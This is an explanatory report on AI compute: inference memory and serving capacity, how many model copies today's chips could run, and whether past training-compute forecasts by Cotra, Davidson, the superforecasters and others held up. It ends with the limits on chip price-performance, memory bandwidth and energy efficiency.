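### How memory limits the size developers can serve

Running a model also requires chips that can store its parameters and read them quickly. Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, which links 72 Nvidia chips. At four bits per parameter, Kimi takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack has 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory, so storage isn't a problem. But the model generates one token at a time, and the chips have to read the parameters again for each token. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second at best, so reading them all once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and a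 reply of 1,000 tokens takes nearly a second. If the rack served only one person, its processors would be idle for almost all of that time.

Operators get around this by serving many people at once, so that reading the parameters once produces everyone's next token. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 people share it. After that, the chips' arithmetic speed is the limit, and adding people only slows everyone down. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the resulting trade-off between cheap tokens and fast replies, including the delays when chips exchange data.

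Each user's conversation also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid processing the whole text again for every new token. For Kimi, a conversation of 8,500 tokens needs about 280 megabytes, which the chips also have to read for every new token. Long texts therefore greatly reduce capacity. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. These estimates allow for real-world inefficiency. In 111 test runs, the chips seemed to achieve about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

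AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, depend heavily on this cache. On OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, agents use five times as many tokens as people do, and more than 85% of those tokens are text the model has already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Long conversations can take up so much of a chip's fast memory that operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory or disks, as SemiAnalysis explains.

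By the same figures, storing Cotra's 300 trillion parameters at four bits each would take 150 terabytes, which would fill 12 racks, or 864 chips. If the model used every parameter for every token, reading them at 30% of peak speed would take about 70 milliseconds. It could then write about 14 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. This estimate leaves out the delays between racks, and a real system would need more racks to hold the conversations. Still, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks by the end of 2025, so memory doesn't rule out a model of this size.

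Cost is the bigger obstacle, because each token would take over 9,000 times as much arithmetic as one of Kimi's. Few customers would pay for that much computation unless the model were far more useful.

### How many copies today's chips could run

A transformative model has to run in many copies, because one copy as good as a scientist adds only one scientist. One of Karnofsky's tests is doing the jobs that earn over half of the world's wages, which would take an enormous number of copies.

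Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, their combined peak is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That could run 20 million copies of a system that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, or 2 million at Cotra's 10^16. If a copy needs 10^20 FLOP/s, as a much higher estimate of the brain's speed implies, the same chips could run only 200.

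For comparison, the world has about 30 million software engineers. But each copy of the model can work 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a full-time employee, so 20 million copies would be equivalent to about 80 million people.

Those numbers are too high. Chips don't reach their peak speed in practice, and some of the 20 million weren't running yet. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation. Chip owners also use them for training and for other tasks, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total combined.

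Dividing the hardware's speed by the speed each copy needs also ignores memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to store 160 billion parameters at four bits each. By Cotra's ratio, a model that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s has about 3 × 10^13 parameters, so storing it would take nearly 200 H100s, even though one is fast enough to run it. Large groups of copies would therefore have to share one stored set of parameters, as Kimi's users do.

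However, a useful system may need much less than 10^15 FLOP/s. When Kimi writes 35 tokens a second, the calculations involving its parameters take only about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Based on peak speed alone, the world's chips could run 9 billion copies. Epoch AI's estimates of actual output imply far fewer. The GB200s and GB300s, which make up about 40% of the world's computing power, could run around 570 million copies at 35 tokens a second on short requests, but only 14 million on very long ones.

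Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, has a benchmark that replays real coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports a result of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that rate, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could serve about 86 million agents. Nvidia has an interest in a good result, but the figure falls within the range that Epoch AI's estimates imply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

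None of these agents can do everything a person can, but they show how many copies of a transformative model could run if it needed only as much computing power as the models of 2026.

The number of copies that could be run also depends on how much compute training takes compared with running the model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^31 FLOP in 90 days. The same chips could afterward run more than 100 million copies at 10^16 FLOP/s each, so any developer able to train the model could also use it on a huge scale. But suppose a model learns as efficiently as a person and needs only 30 years of experience. Chips that process those 30 years in 90 days run at about 120 times the speed of a human brain, so they could run only about 120 copies at human speed. In that case, using the model widely would take far more hardware than training it.

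### Would each copy cost too much?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected training to resemble a human lifetime and running costs to be a major obstacle. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got a 0.4% chance that AI will be doing nearly all valuable work for what human workers cost by 2043. One step requires the cost of running the equivalent of one person to fall below $25 an hour. They gave this a 16% probability, assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

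Their pessimism comes from their estimate of the brain's speed, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. A factor of about 1,000 reflects the complexity of neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues had found that reproducing the signals of a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of about 1,000 units. Another factor of about 100 reflects timing. A neuron fires about once a second but can fire about 100 times a second, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that it also computes when it isn't firing.

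They estimated the price by assuming that an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. At 10^20 FLOP/s, one human equivalent needs 100,000 chips and costs $250,000 an hour. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it costs $2.5 million an hour. They thought costs would have to fall by at least five orders of magnitude to leave enough money for training and robot bodies. Cheaper computation would probably reduce costs by one or two orders of magnitude, and the rest would have to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain.

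This argument depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's computing power. The same calculation gives ten H100s and $25 an hour at 2023 prices with Cotra's 10^16 FLOP/s, but only $2.50 an hour with Carlsmith's 10^15.

Their high figure also seems less relevant here, because the experiment with the artificial network suggests how much computation it would take to simulate a neuron in detail, and a machine may be able to do a brain's work without that detail. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that AI may be as unlike a brain as an aeroplane is a bird. They gave an 80% chance that its computing needs would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, a range that extends down to about Cotra's figure.

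Prices in 2026 are far below $250,000 an hour. At 35 tokens a second, Kimi K2.6 writes 126,000 tokens an hour, for about 50 cents. The same output from GPT-5.5 costs just under $4. The text a model reads costs extra, and agents read a lot. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, or about $37 for each hour of an eight-hour day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agent use by the company's median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. One researcher can run many agents at once, so we can't work out from these sums what a single human equivalent would cost.

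OpenAI's agents aren't human equivalents. OpenAI estimates that they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were writing about a system that can do nearly everything, which may need far more computation, so low prices for weaker systems can't refute them.

But the prices make the central estimate of 10^20 FLOP/s less plausible. Even if OpenAI's agents use 100 times as much computation per second as Kimi, they use hundreds of thousands of times less than that estimate, and they already finish many tasks that take a skilled person hours. If the remaining abilities really require 10^20 FLOP/s, going from today's agents to human performance must take vastly more computation per second than getting this far did.

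The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has also fallen quickly. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* shows that the cost of one correct answer on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750. Epoch AI finds that such costs have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance. These declines are for things AI can already do, so they don't show what abilities it lacks would cost. But they suggest that a system that is too expensive when it first appears may not stay that way for long.

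### Demand for tokens and the capacity to supply them

The hourly price of renting a chip, by contrast, rose by about 30% in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has the total across all providers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. It put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips it considered could comfortably meet that demand if requests are short, but perhaps not if they are as long as those of coding agents. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models involved are. Much of the growth may also be text that agents reread, which takes much less computation to process than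 new text.

Capacity for agents has since turned out to be growing faster than that. Epoch AI built an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, because serving capacity can improve much more than raw speed (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) applies the index to all AI chips sold and finds that capacity grew 4.6 times in one year, while peak 8-bit arithmetic speed grew only 2.6 times.

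*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on this work, explains the difference. The comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the index assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens already in the cache, which makes memory important to the result. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, provide about 73% of this capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic. One GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, which are from an earlier generation. The index measures potential performance. In a test with the newer model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half of what the index predicted.

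Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the next generation of Nvidia chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2. Even growth of 4.6 times a year is less than half the growth rate of tokens. If the shortage continues, Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and companies to reserve them for valuable work such as coding, while most people use smaller ones. Anthropic has already lowered its usage limits at busy times.

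Running a model that could do a professional's job would be worth more than most current uses of AI chips, so its owner could outbid other customers, and the number of copies would be limited by the total supply of chips. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the number of copies that could run at 10^16 FLOP/s per copy would grow from 2 million to a billion in under six years. At 10^20 FLOP/s per copy, it would take about 14 years to grow from 200 to a billion.

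## How far has training compute come, and were the forecasts right?

Between 2020 and 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known run.

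Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is four to six times a year. A line through GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 alone rises a little more slowly, at just over four times a year. Epoch AI's estimate uses many more models. GPT-3 was also probably further ahead of its rivals than Grok 4 was, which makes the growth between them look slower.

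### How outsiders estimate a training run

Training compute is easy to estimate when a developer publishes the details. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second, so the total is 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying GPT-3's parameter count by its number of training tokens, and then by six, gives the same figure.

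In October 2021, the developers of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, reported the hardware they used but not how long the training took. Lohn and Musser therefore couldn't calculate the total training compute from the hardware, so they used figures the same developers had published for a planned model with a trillion parameters instead.

Analysts can guess a closed model's parameter count from its price, but they must also guess how much data it was trained on. John Crox, who updated Davidson's forecasting model with newer data in 2025, used prices this way for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The resulting compute estimates could easily be off by a factor of several.

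Newer models sometimes take less compute to train than older ones. GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, because OpenAI cut back on initial training and the reasoning training it relied on instead still took little compute. Training compute for OpenAI's main models therefore probably fell in 2025, the same year that xAI set the record.

Much less is known about 2026. In November Epoch AI tested several recent closed models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders can only guess how much compute was used to train them. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by that month. The largest of these models may have used that much or far less, so Grok 4's figure is only a lower bound on the true record.

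### What the largest site could train

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Epoch AI estimates that it can compute as fast as 1.5 million H100 chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 and 40% utilisation, it would deliver 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

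| Training run | Compute | Time on such a site |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10 days |
| Cotra's short-horizon anchor, with 2020 algorithms | 10^31 FLOP | 530 years |

A company might not use the whole site for one run, because it also needs chips for customers and experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, roughly 6% of what it spent on compute in 2024.

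The finished model would also be expensive to run. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 5 × 10^27 FLOP is enough to train a dense model with 6.6 trillion parameters on about 130 trillion tokens. Generating each token would take about 200 times as much arithmetic as it does with Kimi K2.6. The company could train a smaller model on more text instead, but it would get less improvement from the extra compute.

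Coordinating that many chips is also difficult, because they constantly have to pass results to one another. Megatron-Turing was so big that its developers had to spread each copy of the model over 280 chips, and they used 4,480 chips in total. Developers have evidently split up training much further since then, because 4,480 H100s at 40% utilisation would have needed almost nine years to train Grok 4. Lohn and Musser wrote that some experts had doubted this was possible for models like GPT-3. Larger runs still create more traffic between chips, which can lose more time waiting for it.

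### Cotra and Davidson against the data

Crox compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Astral Codex Ten, which reported the comparison in 2026, finds that both forecasters came close on how fast spending would rise and computing would get cheaper. Their big mistake was underestimating growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. They expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

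Crox's figure of 10.7 is the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and a threefold gain from better algorithms. (The two appearances of 3.6 are a coincidence.) Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to add only about 30% a year, which implies that they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold. Over five years, their forecast was too low by a factor of almost four for physical compute and about 65 for algorithms. Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Neither forecaster allowed for training runs getting longer, which explains some of their underestimate of physical compute.

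Crox's figure of 3.6 for the yearly growth factor of physical compute is well below Epoch AI's current figure of five, probably because of how he calculated it. He multiplied the growth in spending, in compute per dollar and in the length of training runs, while Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train particular models. The two methods should agree, but the data Crox had in 2025 showed spending growing 2.6-fold a year and chips improving by 35%, which multiply to 3.5, while the direct estimate of compute growth was 4.6. He learned from Epoch AI that the 35% depended heavily on the years measured.

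The figures from November 2026 fit together better. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together imply that physical compute grows 5.2-fold. The 3.6 figure was therefore probably too low. If physical compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms still contributed a factor of three, effective compute grew about 15-fold a year. Cotra's and Davidson's spending forecasts would then be further off than Astral Codex Ten suggests, although their largest error would still be on algorithms.

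These differences have a large effect on dates. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Effective compute would take about seven years to cover that gap if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and less than four if it grew 10.7-fold.

Astral Codex Ten says that Davidson's model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers, which fits what many forecasters now expect. But the new growth rates alone moved the date of full automation only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox cutting the compute requirement from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

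Crox reached the lower requirement by estimating how much AI could already do. He put the systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP and estimated that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model has a gap of six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so Crox counted up from 2.5%. He acknowledged that this figure was hard to support with evidence and thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible. The match with current expectations therefore depends partly on a new guess about the requirement, as well as on better data about growth.

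Cotra's model was also too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the middle of today's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten notes that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out one reason. The model used single values for how fast prices would fall and how fast algorithms would improve, when it should have used a range for each and let the rates change over time.

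### The slowdown that Lohn and Musser predicted

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. In January 2022, many people believed it was still doubling at that rate. That month, Lohn and Musser published a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, predicting that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

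Their main argument was about cost. By the end of 2021, a training run on the trend would have used about 9 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $450 million at Google's cloud prices. By May 2023, a single run would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would have cost more than the GDP of the United States. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. There were also too few chips. By the end of 2025, training one model would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

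They were right that the trend would not last. If it had continued, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, nearly a thousand times as much as Grok 4. The trend may have ended before they wrote, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied for its release date.

They were less successful at predicting what came next. They expected compute to keep growing, but thought progress would depend far more on better algorithms and on systems built for particular problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They advised governments to concentrate on attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Compute then grew about fivefold a year, which was slower than the old trend of elevenfold but still enormous, and developers continued to improve their models largely by using more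 of it.

In a side calculation, they estimated that a GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take at least 4 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. The actual GPT-4 took about half that much compute, so the compute estimate was close.

### The superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Just over 30 of them answered each question about compute. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's assumptions.

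The spending forecasts were far too low. The median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, probably cost about $50 million. The median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the cost of the most expensive run would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. If the $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, OpenAI passed that level about 25 years early.

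They also underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. They expected 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024, while Cotra predicted in 2022 that it would be 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025. The best chips had already exceeded both figures by 2023. Much of the gap between the forecasts exists because the question asked for a chip's retail price, whereas Cotra assumed that big companies pay two to three times less.

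To be fair, the superforecasters made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out and before OpenAI announced GPT-4. The question also counted unreleased models, but few forecasters seem to have considered that the most expensive run might be secret. Many estimated what the largest runs cost at the time and multiplied that by a modest factor. The superforecasters did better on algorithms, where they expected faster progress than Cotra did.

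Cotra's original forecast of total compute was close. In 2020 she expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which implies 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. This was partly luck, because two errors cancelled out. GPT-4.5 seems to have cost less than half of what she expected, and she later raised her figure for compute per dollar almost tenfold. Her growth rate was also too low, but she started from a higher base. She assumed that somebody would spend $20 million on a run by the end of 2020, while GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million.

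Hadshar also put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left her compute requirement unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance by 2070. Their own median answer was 3.75%, for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, so most of their doubt must have come from something other than the price of computing.

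### What the record says about the requirement

An accurate forecast of spending and chip prices doesn't show how much compute developers need. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Astral Codex Ten, makes this objection and argues that estimating the requirement is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

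It is too early to say how wrong she was, but the objection is right that the two kinds of forecast are separate. For example, a single H100 now does about ten times as many operations per second as Moravec thought the brain does, yet his 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010 failed. By 1999 he had already moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Past training runs give some evidence about how much training compute transformative AI would require. Cotra ruled out any requirement smaller than the compute used to train AlphaStar, and Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes a similar adjustment because runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

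More recent runs can test Cotra's anchors in the same way, once their compute is converted to its equivalent with the 2020 algorithms her figures assume. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of her lifetime anchor, which now looks much too low. She gave that anchor only a 5% weight, so dropping it barely changes her forecast. A 100-day run on an entire site like Colossus 2 in 2026 would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, not far below the 10^31 of her short-horizon anchor, which she weighted at 20%. Developers may be able to test that anchor within a few years. The conversion assumes that algorithms have improved as much for a transformative model as for the models researchers have measured, and nobody can check that yet.

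Recent models haven't passed even a modest version of the test. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on some of its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

Astral Codex Ten gives a more favorable view of the anchors, saying they match both how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go. The second claim is only an impression, because a run equivalent to 10^29 FLOP can't show whether the requirement is 3 × 10^34, as in Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, or 10^41, as in her evolution anchor. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach the lower requirement in about five years and the higher one in about twelve.

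## How much more can better chips provide?

Training compute grows when developers spend more and when each dollar buys more. Epoch AI reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. The estimate is based on how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter, after inflation.

Average performance per dollar grew in jumps because a new generation of chips affects the average only once customers switch to it, and some generations are much better value than others. In early 2023, a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 or H200 bought only about 27% more performance than one spent on the older A100. Switching to those chips therefore did little for the average, which stayed nearly flat through mid-2024. It then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

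A rate of 49% is almost exactly the 1.5-fold yearly growth that forecasters often assume for the long run. Crox's data from 2025 gave a lower rate of 35% a year, and Cotra's assumption of a doubling every 2.5 years comes to 32%. Over ten years, 49% annual growth multiplies the compute a dollar buys by 54, while 35% growth multiplies it by 20. We can't tell which rate will last from less than four years of data with one big jump in the middle.

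Longer records have problems too. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures peak speed in a 32-bit number format, although AI training typically uses shorter and faster formats. It also counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

### Where the gains come from

Chips are made of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Extra transistors give designers room for more processing units and memory, but don't automatically make a chip faster. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistors shrinks only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If density rises with the square of that change, the same area will hold about 1.6 times as many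 transistors. Physics allows much smaller transistors, so density can keep rising, but on that roadmap it will rise slowly.

Designers can also use the transistors better. A general-purpose processor devotes much of its circuitry to controlling which instructions run and when. Graphics chips (GPUs) share control circuitry among many arithmetic units. Nvidia has also added tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), the main operation in a neural network.

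Ho and colleagues estimate how much chips could still gain from specialisation. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. They guess that at least a third of the chip serves such operations, or about 49,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800, so perfect specialisation would give roughly a factor of ten. No real chip could get all of that, because something has to control the multipliers. Bitcoin-mining chips gained several orders of magnitude from specialisation, but they repeat one fixed calculation. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that AI has no single calculation to build a chip around.

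Using fewer bits per number is the clearest case of a gain that runs out. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors, so designers have moved AI arithmetic from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and now 4. Shorter numbers take less memory, move faster, and need much smaller circuits. A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. Sharma (2026) reports in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that manufacturers claim each halving improves efficiency two- to fourfold.

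Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two. Even at four bits, chips need a workaround in which each small block of numbers shares a scaling factor. Developers do use such formats, and DeepSeek V4 relies on one called MXFP4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*. Training is more sensitive to rounding than running a finished model, so some developers still train in 8 or 16 bits. They can halve precision once or twice more on existing chips.

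Growth within a single number format is a better guide to what can continue. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 36% a year, driven by better manufacturing, more transistors and designs specialised for AI. Shorter formats and tensor cores added further gains.

Manufacturers can also build bigger chips. A Blackwell chip joins two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. A Chinese blog post, *通往AGI之路(1)* (2024), calculates that a GB200 rack is 5.6 times as fast as a rack of H100s. A factor of 1.25 comes from better dies, a factor of two from putting two dies in each chip, and a factor of 2.25 from fitting 72 chips into the rack instead of 32. Most of the increase therefore comes from using more silicon. Nvidia can do this again, but customers pay for the extra silicon and the electricity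 it uses. The advantage of packing the dies close together is that they can exchange data faster.

### Memory and links

Memory has improved far more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) measures both in Nvidia's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. The last column of this table converts each doubling time into growth over a decade.

| Property of the chip | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
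|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 127-fold |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 years | 63-fold |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.3 to 3.4 years | 8-fold |
| Price at release | 5 years | 4-fold |
| Power consumption | 15 years | 1.6-fold |

After a decade, a dollar bought about 32 times as much 16-bit speed but only about twice as much memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Limited bandwidth is a serious constraint for AI agents because their conversations are long.

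Chipmakers can still keep making memory faster. Sharma puts the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin chip, which enters volume production in 2026, at about 22 terabytes a second, up from 8 for the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024. That is a 2.75-fold increase in two years, compared with about 1.5-fold on the long-run trend. But this kind of memory is hard to make in quantity. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala identifies memory and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

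Links between chips can keep improving too, but distance limits them. At the H100's clock speed, light travels 16 centimetres per cycle, so a signal can't cross a large machine and return before the next cycle begins. Sending a bit to another chip also takes more energy than sending it across the same chip, up to about 17 times as much according to figures that Ho and colleagues collected. Designers can add more wires or replace copper with optical fibre, but signals will still take longer to reach distant chips than nearby ones.

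### Energy per operation

If a data centre has a fixed power supply, its total computation depends on how many operations its chips perform per joule, however cheap the chips are. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. A gigawatt could power about 1.4 million H100s, ignoring the power used by cooling and other equipment. Chips that performed twice as many operations per joule would double the compute from the same gigawatt.

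Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a rate equivalent to a doubling every two years. Progress was faster from 1946 to 2000, when efficiency doubled every 1.5 years, but then slowed to a doubling every 2.7 years, according to measurements by Jonathan Koomey and colleagues that Ho and colleagues cite.

Much of Rubin's extra speed over the B200 comes from using about twice as much power. Sharma calculates that Rubin performs fewer 4-bit operations per joule, 2.5 × 10^13 against the B200's 4 × 10^13. But his B200 figure may be too high, because it is ten times his figure for 16-bit arithmetic on the same chip. If efficiency doubled each time the number of bits was halved, the B200's 4-bit figure would be only 1.6 × 10^13, and Rubin would be about 1.5 times as efficient.

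Most of the energy goes to moving data. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations, so a chip has to use each number many times to make reading it worthwhile. Within the chip, the main difficulty is reducing the energy used by the wires. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but charging a centimetre of wire takes about as much electric charge as it did in 2007, and the total length of wire has grown.

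Electricity is still a small part of the cost. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years would cost about $3,000 at US industrial prices. If price-performance keeps growing 49% a year and energy efficiency 40%, electricity will take about 37 years to cost as much as the chips. If efficiency stopped improving while chips kept getting cheaper, it would take only six.

### How far can silicon go?

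The best-known physical limit on computing is due to the physicist Rolf Landauer. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost information has to leave the machine as heat. The minimum energy is

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. This number can't be compared directly with a chip's FLOP per joule, because even one 4-bit multiplication involves dozens of transistors. Practical chips also need to operate one or two orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit, or random heat would flip their bits.

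Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a more realistic ceiling for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. They added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + capacitance per metre × length per wire × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire stores per volt. For each quantity, they chose a range from what seems practical to what physics might allow, then repeatedly drew random values from it. The voltage range was 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Wire energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy by a factor of 12. But lower voltages make it harder to tell whether a switch is on or off.

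The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

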